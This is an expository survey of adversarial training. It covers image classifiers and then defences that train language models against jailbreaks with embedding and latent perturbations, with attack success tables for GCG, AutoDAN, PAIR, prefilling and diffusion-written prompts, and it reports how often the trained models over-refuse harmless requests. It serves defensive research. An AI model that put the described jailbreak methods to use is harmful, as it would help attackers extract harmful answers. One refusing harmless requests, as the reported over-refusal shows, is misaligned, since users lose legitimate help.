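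Each weak feature equals ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With d = 10,000 of them and η = 3/√d = 0.03, their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift that mean to −0.03y, and the sign then matches the label 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

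Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can combine the advantages of both kinds of feature. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most 19δ:

| Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |

The conflict comes from inputs whose strong feature points to +1 while the weak ones point to −1. Without an attack, 5% of the inputs labelled −1 have this pattern, while under attack 95% of the inputs labelled +1 do. If a classifier answers −1 on these inputs, each point of clean accuracy it gains lowers its robust accuracy by 19 points. More training data cannot remove this trade-off, because it applies to every classifier.

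Experiments on real images gave some support to the feature-based explanation. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training gave those pixels none. They also found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but that the benefit shrank and then became a loss as they added more. That pattern also fits Kurakin and colleagues' view of adversarial training as a regulariser, so it does not favour the feature-based explanation over theirs.

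### The reply from separated classes

The proof requires classes that overlap. The classes in the example overlap because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the noise has no upper limit. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked for overlap in real image datasets by measuring the max-norm distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset, on the 0-to-1 scale. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broader ones.

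| Dataset | Attack size ε | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

(For SVHN, the researchers left out three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257. Restricted ImageNet also had a few such images.)

If every image of one class lies at least 2r from every image of another, a classifier can have perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy against attacks smaller than r. Assigning each input to the class of the nearest image achieves this, because an image changed by less than r stays less than r from its own class and more than r from the others. On CIFAR-10, r could be 0.106, more than three times the usual ε. The MNIST classes are far enough apart even for ε = 0.3.

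Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these tasks. That seems right for the benchmark images, but training may still not find a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The classifier in the proof requires every possible image of every class, while training uses only a sample.

Their experiments suggest that the difficulty is in generalizing from that sample to new images. A PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of its clean training images and 93.5% of those images under a 10-step attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. So the network was both accurate and robust on its training images, but most of that robustness did not carry over to test images. An ordinary network's clean accuracy fell by only 6.2 points between training and test images.

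Dropout narrowed the gap somewhat. In a network trained with TRADES, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and clean accuracy from 84.5% to 84.7%. Ordinary training gave 93.8% clean accuracy.

### How TRADES sets the balance

TRADES, one of the training methods compared above at larger attack sizes, gives the developer direct control over the trade-off. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started by splitting the errors under attack into two parts:

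robust error = clean error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a class boundary for an allowed change to push them across. TRADES has one loss term for each part:

L( f(x), y ) + β · max L( f(x), f(x′) ) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f(x) is the network's class probabilities and L is the cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for β. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second compares the outputs on the clean and attacked images without using the label. The search for the attacked image starts from a slightly shifted image, as in the similar label-free attack that Kurakin and colleagues mentioned.

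In an extreme example, a line is divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between −1 and +1. A classifier that follows the stripes has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that always answers +1 has 50% clean error and 50% robust error. The solution approaches the stripe-following classifier as β goes to zero and the constant classifier as β grows without limit.

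On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with several values of β and tested it with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β increases, the gain in robust accuracy shrinks relative to the loss in clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4, while raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, clean accuracy changed by only about a quarter of a point across the whole range of β.

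With β = 6, a wide network reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the PGD-trained network of 2017. Much of this 9.6-point gain in robust accuracy turned out to depend on when training stopped.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can do much harm to test accuracy, which rarely happens in ordinary deep learning. On CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy jumped soon after epoch 100, when the schedule first cut the learning rate. It then declined for the rest of the run while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising, a pattern they called robust overfitting. The table compares each network at its best point with its average over the last five epochs, under PGD with a max-norm limit.

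| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | At the end | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 points |

The final ImageNet figure is rough because it varied by about 9 points from epoch to epoch. With L2 attacks, the declines on CIFAR-10 and SVHN were smaller, at 2.7 and 1.2 points.

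The simplest remedy is early stopping. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the weights that scored best. A ResNet-18 chosen this way had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, 0.2 points below the highest it reached during training.

Early stopping also explains most of TRADES's apparent lead. The published TRADES result came from weights saved soon after the first cut in the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training, stopped at its best point and tested with the same network design and attack, reached 57.7%, slightly more than the 56.6% reported for TRADES. They chose that stopping point on the test set, which inflates the result a little. TRADES is therefore more useful for adjusting the balance between clean accuracy and robustness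 than for increasing robustness.

None of the usual remedies for overfitting beat early stopping when training ran to the end. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, gave 51.2%, and mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 50.9%. Penalties on large weights did worse. Wider networks were more robust at their best point, but their robustness also declined with further training. Weight averaging can improve on early stopping, though. It added 6 points in the FastAT Benchmark, where Pan and Yao also selected networks on held-out images.

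### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that a network loses robustness it already had because it stops using features that several classes share. Wheels, for example, appear on both automobiles and trucks. They help the network rule out the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, which is useful under attack, but they also raise the score of the wrong vehicle.

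Training would make the network rely less on a feature that two classes share, because such a feature can lower the loss only so far. Suppose a wheel raises the truck and automobile scores equally and nothing else distinguishes the classes. However strong the feature becomes, the probability of "truck" cannot exceed 50%, so the cross-entropy loss cannot fall below 0.69. A feature found only on trucks does not impose this limit. Early in training, when the loss on attacked images is high, both features reduce it. Later, the network can lower its training loss further by relying on the truck-only feature, even if that feature is less dependable on new images.

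To measure the effect, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each feature in the last layer contributed to the score of the correct class on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions for each class and compared the classes. The overlap between classes grew until epoch 108 of 200, when the network was most robust, and had shrunk considerably by the end. Training with a larger ε increased both the drop in overlap and the robust overfitting.

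They also tested knowledge distillation, in which the network learns from another network's probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels. A target such as "80% truck, 15% automobile" penalises shared features less. With distillation, the overlap hardly changed between the best point in training and the end, and there was little robust overfitting.

This fits the account well, but it is mostly a correlation. Softer labels also reduce the benefit of memorising individual training images, and Wei and colleagues accept that such memorisation is part of what happens late in training. A more direct test would keep the all-or-nothing labels, force the network to retain its shared features and check whether robustness still declines.

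### Why robustness needs more data

The large gap in accuracy between training and test images suggests that robust networks need more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues made this argument in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), using a linear classification task in which robustness to max-norm attacks takes more training examples than clean accuracy does.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each of 10,000 features equals 0.2 times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier's weights are the average of its training examples, each multiplied by its label. With a single training example, the weights are mostly noise, but the resulting errors largely cancel on a clean input. The margin averages 400 with a standard deviation of about 100, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

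An attack with ε = 0.1 lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which adds up the sizes of the weights, so the noise in them no longer cancels. With one training example, the margin falls by about 814 and the classifier is almost always wrong. With ten, the weights are less noisy, the margin falls by only about 301, and robust accuracy is about 99.6%. One example was enough for clean accuracy, but robustness took several more, even though the two don't conflict in this task.

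Extra images help in practice as well. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled photographs to the CIFAR-10 training set and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. This raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with early stopping from 53.1% to 59.8%. No other addition they tried clearly improved on early stopping alone.

### Scaling up with generated images

Later work generated extra images with diffusion models, which learn from existing pictures how to turn random noise into new ones. By 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues had used generated images to reach 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how much further this approach could go in their 2024 paper, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*.

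They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million generated images, using TRADES with β = 5 and a 10-step attack. They also varied the quality of the images, which they scored by how closely the generated images match real ones in their overall statistics. To the results they fitted the formula

loss = A/Nˢ + B/Dᵗ + E,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. Better images lower both B and E. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data.

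Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with the usual 6 × N × D for language models. The difference is largely because an image network applies each weight at many positions in the picture, and because every update includes an attack. According to the fit, with good images, N and D should increase at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into a network about three times as large and about three times as many images.

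By this measure, the record-holding network of 2023 was too large for the amount of data it had. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third the size on more images and reached 71.59%. Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. They trained it on 500 million samples, including 300 million different generated images, using more than 10²¹ operations.

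### The predicted ceiling and the human comparison

The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 GPUs. The runs behind the fit used at most about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of more than a billion. A second formula with a different shape gave a similar ceiling, but this agreement doesn't show whether the trend continues that far beyond the data. The prediction also assumes that training methods and network designs stay the same.

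To see whether the ceiling might be real, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions and then the originals. Their accuracy was about 64% on the attacked images, about 25 points lower than on the originals. If people got all the other test images right, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 would score 85.3%.

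The team used its own answers and the participants' to judge 727 of the attacked images invalid, because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of these, most participants gave the same wrong label as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%.

Three people from one research team are a very small sample, and the close match with the ceiling may be partly luck. The team also checked only images that the network got wrong, so removing invalid ones could only raise the network's score. Still, the finding is consistent with Addepalli and colleagues' example of a frog image that came to look like a deer. It also qualifies the argument from separated classes, because a classifier may be able to keep the original label everywhere within the allowed range, but for some images that label stops being correct.

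### The highest scores and a doubt about generated images

In July 2026, Bunzel listed the networks at the top of RobustBench, whose newest entries date from 2024:

| | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | WideResNet-94-16 | Swin-L |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 75.28% | 62.12% |
| Clean accuracy | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| Clean accuracy of the best ordinary classifier | 99.5% | 91.0% |

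Both use MeanSparse, a method that modifies a network after training by suppressing small variations in its features. The CIFAR-10 network has the same design as Bartoldson and colleagues' best one and almost the same clean accuracy, so it is presumably a modified copy. If so, its training used the same 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ operations. Bunzel gives no compute figure for Swin-L, a large transformer, but reports that 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet networks used no extra training data. Larger networks seem to do better on ImageNet too. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that they generally do under AutoAttack.

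Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that generated images may inflate such scores, because a very large set of them will include some that closely resemble particular test images. The generated sets were more similar to the test set than the original training images were, when compared by the features a network extracts, and the test images with the closest matches gained the most robustness. Training on only the generated images most similar to the test images, about 1% of the total, could give robustness comparable to training on all of them.

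The 1% result shows that close matches provide much of the benefit, although a developer could pick out those images only by looking at the test set. It does not by itself show that the scores are inflated. If a generator covers the range of possible pictures densely enough, any new photograph of the same kind will also have close matches, and the robustness will carry over to it.

Pan and Yao, who worked on that paper, later banned generated and other outside data from the FastAT Benchmark. The ban makes training methods easier to compare but does not show whether the high scores are real. New test photographs, collected in the same way as CIFAR-10, would be a better check. If Pan and colleagues are right, networks trained on generated images should lose more robust accuracy on the new photographs than networks trained only on the original data.

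## Adversarial training of language models with PGD on embeddings

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give a harmful answer its developers trained it to refuse. Adversarial training can also target jailbreaks, but FGSM and PGD cannot produce them directly. Both methods change an input by small amounts, but a language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, with no intermediate values between them.

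An attacker can instead search through combinations of tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token suffixes to add to a request. GCG, a common attack, uses gradients to pick promising substitutions but still has to run the model to test each one. R2D2, a 2024 method and the first to make language models more robust to several kinds of attack, ran a short GCG search during training. Each search took five steps, with 513 forward passes and one backward pass per step, or 2,570 passes in all.

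### Perturbing the embeddings

The first layer of a language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Embeddings can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to replace the token search. They add a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token i in a harmful request x, and adjust it over ten steps:

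δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ)) ), with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every token.

E(x) is the sequence of embeddings and ŷ is a harmful answer from the training data. The attack raises the probability of that answer, whereas the usual attack in image training only lowers the probability of the right one. The limit ε applies to the length of each token's perturbation. Xhonneux and colleagues set it relative to the average size of the model's embeddings, at 0.05 for Mistral-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. The perturbed embeddings usually match no real tokens, so nobody could type such an attack, and training against it is useful only if the resistance carries over to text attacks.

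### The training objective

Their main method, CAT, minimises the sum of three terms:

- Toward: −0.5 · log p(y | E(x) + δ), where y is always "Sorry, I can't do that."
- Away: 0.5 · log p(ŷ | E(x) + δ), which falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely.
- Utility: −log p(yᵤ | xᵤ), for ordinary requests xᵤ with good answers yᵤ.

The third term is meant to stop the model from minimising the first two by refusing everything. Training used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

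The away term has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 0.01% lowers the term by 2.3, even though the answer was already unlikely. In early experiments this term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. The researchers therefore set a cut-off for each of the toward and away terms, beyond which the term has only a thousandth of its usual effect on the weights.

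A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary examples. It compares the trained model with the original and pushes the quantity

h = log[ p(y | E(x) + δ) / p₀(y | x) ] − log[ p(ŷ | E(x) + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x) ]

towards 1/(2β), where p₀ is the original model's probability. With β = 0.25 the target is 2, so the odds of refusing rather than giving the harmful answer should end up about 7.4 times as high as in the original. Overshooting the target raises the loss, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour.

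### How much computing it saves

An embedding attack takes 20 passes, ten forward and ten backward. Xhonneux and colleagues counted 165.6 million passes in total for R2D2 training, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. R2D2 therefore needed 299 times as many passes as CAPO and about 708 times as many as CAT.

The saving in GPU time is about tenfold, which is large but much smaller than the saving in passes. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca et al., 2025) reports that training Zephyr-7B with R2D2 takes 128 GPU-hours and costs $192, based on figures from R2D2's developers, while training it with CAT takes about 13 GPU-hours and costs about $20. Counting passes overstates the saving in time because a GPU can easily process many of GCG's candidates in parallel.

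### Attack success and lost usefulness

The researchers tested each model on 40 harmful requests, so each request is worth 2.5 percentage points. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreaks, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. MT-Bench scores the quality of conversation out of 10. The last column shows the share of 40 harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", that the model answered.

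| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 4.64 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
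| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 6.74 | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 75% | 60% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT* | 5% | 0% | 10% | 5.51 | 99% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0% | 0% | 60%† | 5.74 | 42.5% |

*One table in the paper labels this model CAPO, but the text and the training settings identify it as CAT.
†The paper's text gives 40%.

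Adversarial training on embeddings also made every model more resistant to GCG and AutoDAN. It protected less reliably against PAIR, which still succeeded on 77.5% of requests against Mistral-7B and was no less successful than before against Phi-3-mini trained with CAT.

The perturbations were essential. CAPO training lowered GCG's success on Gemma by 52.5 points with them but by only 2.5 points, or one request, without them. Training with a single attack step of size ε did at least as well, lowering GCG's success by 62.5 points, but the researchers tested that version only against GCG. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated this correlation from four models.

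Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by 0.2 to 3.6 points, but this understates the loss of usefulness. The standard test omits the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's turn in a conversation, and without it a model may not refuse as it does in real use. With the template, Zephyr refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions after CAT training and 308 after R2D2 training. The R2D2 model also refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", apparently because the harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands.

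### Perturbing internal activations

Latent adversarial training moves the perturbation deeper into the model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) perturbed the activations (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) at four layers spread through the network, each with its own ε. They reasoned that models represent concepts more abstractly in the middle layers, so an attack there may reach the source of a behaviour more directly.

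Their full method for jailbreaks also perturbs the embeddings. On Llama-3-8B they compared it with refusal training, which uses toward and away terms but no perturbations:

| Training | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% | 100% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% | 100% |
| With embedding and latent perturbations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

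Refusal training alone accounted for most of the gain against GCG and against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, but it made PAIR more successful. On Llama-2-7B, the full method took over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer GPU-hours than R2D2.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used latent perturbations to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, and to remove dangerous knowledge from models. The knowledge removal was fragile, since retraining on two examples recovered 59.9% of the lost performance on average, compared with 74.7% when the knowledge was removed without latent perturbations.

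### Combining text attacks with perturbations

Dékány and colleagues suspected that CAT failed against rewritten requests because it searched only near the original wording. Their method, MixAT, paraphrases half of the harmful requests, each with one of 40 persuasion strategies, and then starts the embedding attack from the paraphrase. They tested seven kinds of attack, including plain requests, and counted a request as broken if any attack succeeded. XSTest contains 250 safe requests that resemble unsafe ones.

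| Model | Training | Broken by at least one attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | Paraphrases and perturbations, separately | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% |
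| Llama-3-8B | Latent, published model | 40.0% | 63.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 100% | 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | CAT | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MixAT | 7.5% | 47.2% |

CAT looks much weaker here than in its original tests because the attacker can try every attack and needs only one to succeed. MixAT was far more robust, and training Zephyr with it cost about $11, less than with CAT, because it needed fewer updates. But Llama-3-8B trained with MixAT refused 60% of the safe requests in XSTest. Adding some GCG examples to Zephyr's training halved the share of requests for which an attack succeeded, to 7.5%, at a cost of about $80.

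When the researchers generated all the adversarial examples in advance, on the original model, the share of broken requests on Llama-3-8B rose from 25% to 52.5%.

### How far the robustness carries over to text

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, found a text attack that defeats most of these models. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text at any position. Given a harmful answer, the diffusion model writes prompts that could plausibly have come before that answer. The prompts read like natural requests and are not tailored to any particular target model. The table gives success rates on 100 harmful requests to Llama-3-8B. The "any attack" column also covers plain requests and random variations of the wording.

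| Training | GCG | PAIR | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

(The unmodified model's XSTest score was 98% in the previous table, so the two groups must have measured it differently.)

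Hu and colleagues attribute the failure to the limited reach of embedding perturbations, which find the worst change near each training prompt but don't help with natural prompts far from all of them. Their method, DAT, runs the embedding attack on 16 prompts written by a diffusion model for each harmful request. Both the added prompts and the perturbations matter. When training left out the perturbations, random variations of the wording still broke 88% of requests.

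DAT has an advantage in this test because it trains on prompts from the same kind of generator that produces the most damaging attack. The harmful requests in training and testing came from different collections, so DAT did not simply memorise them, but an unfamiliar attack would be a fairer comparison. DAT's advantage does not affect the result for the older methods, whose robustness carried over to GCG, partly to PAIR, and hardly at all to the diffusion prompts.

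Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, found another gap with an attack that hides requests in computer code. On Llama-3-8B, latent training reduced the average harmfulness score under this attack only from 22.3 to 19.2 out of 100, and DAT to 19.0. They attribute this to each perturbation aiming at one fixed kind of harmful answer. Their method uses no target answer. It trains many perturbations at an early layer to change a later layer's activations in ways that differ as much as possible, and it lowered the score to 8.3.

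Some theory also addresses why embedding attacks should help. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, studied simplified transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt. They proved an upper bound on the error under input attacks that falls as the ε used on the embeddings grows. But part of the bound does not shrink with ε, and a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error. The setting is also very different from chatbots refusing requests.

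### Over-refusal in later work

The main drawback is still that models refuse harmless requests, though the measured refusal rate depends heavily on the test. Sheshadri and colleagues' model answered 99.8% of ordinary requests. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on OR-Bench, a set of safe but borderline requests, and found that latent training raised refusals from 10.0% to 38.4%, DAT raised them to 27.4%, and their own method raised them to 19.5%. Their training data included other OR-Bench requests, so refusals might be more common on unfamiliar ones.

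Answer quality can also suffer. Fu and Wang had a judge model compare each model's answers with those of an older reference model. CAT cut Mistral-7B's win rate from 91.0% to 15.8%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 91.1% to 77.1%. Fu and Wang proposed a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions. With this penalty, Vicuna-7B's win rate was 65.1%, compared with 36.7% under CAT, but most attacks succeeded slightly more often. They also gave the adversarial terms a fifth of the weight they had in CAT. The lower weight alone could explain the better answers, especially since changing the strength of the penalty made little difference.

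In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) kept the existing attacks but gave more weight to the examples with the highest loss. Average attack success on Mistral-7B fell from 44.1% to 20.6% with CAPO and from 10.0% to 5.6% with CAT. On Llama-3-8B, one version reduced attack success to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of simple harmless requests.

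*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) reports a better balance with a related method. The method repeatedly finds a direction in the activations that the model relies on to refuse, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. Averaged over five models, six attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time, and the models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests. The training data included 200 XSTest requests to discourage over-refusal.

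### Released models

Several of these groups have published the weights of their trained models, including Sheshadri and colleagues, who also put a chat version online. They describe it as a demonstration of one technique, "not a product", and give a prompt that still breaks it. The published models are academic modifications of open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion weights, and they don't show whether any AI company uses embedding or latent perturbations to train the models it sells.
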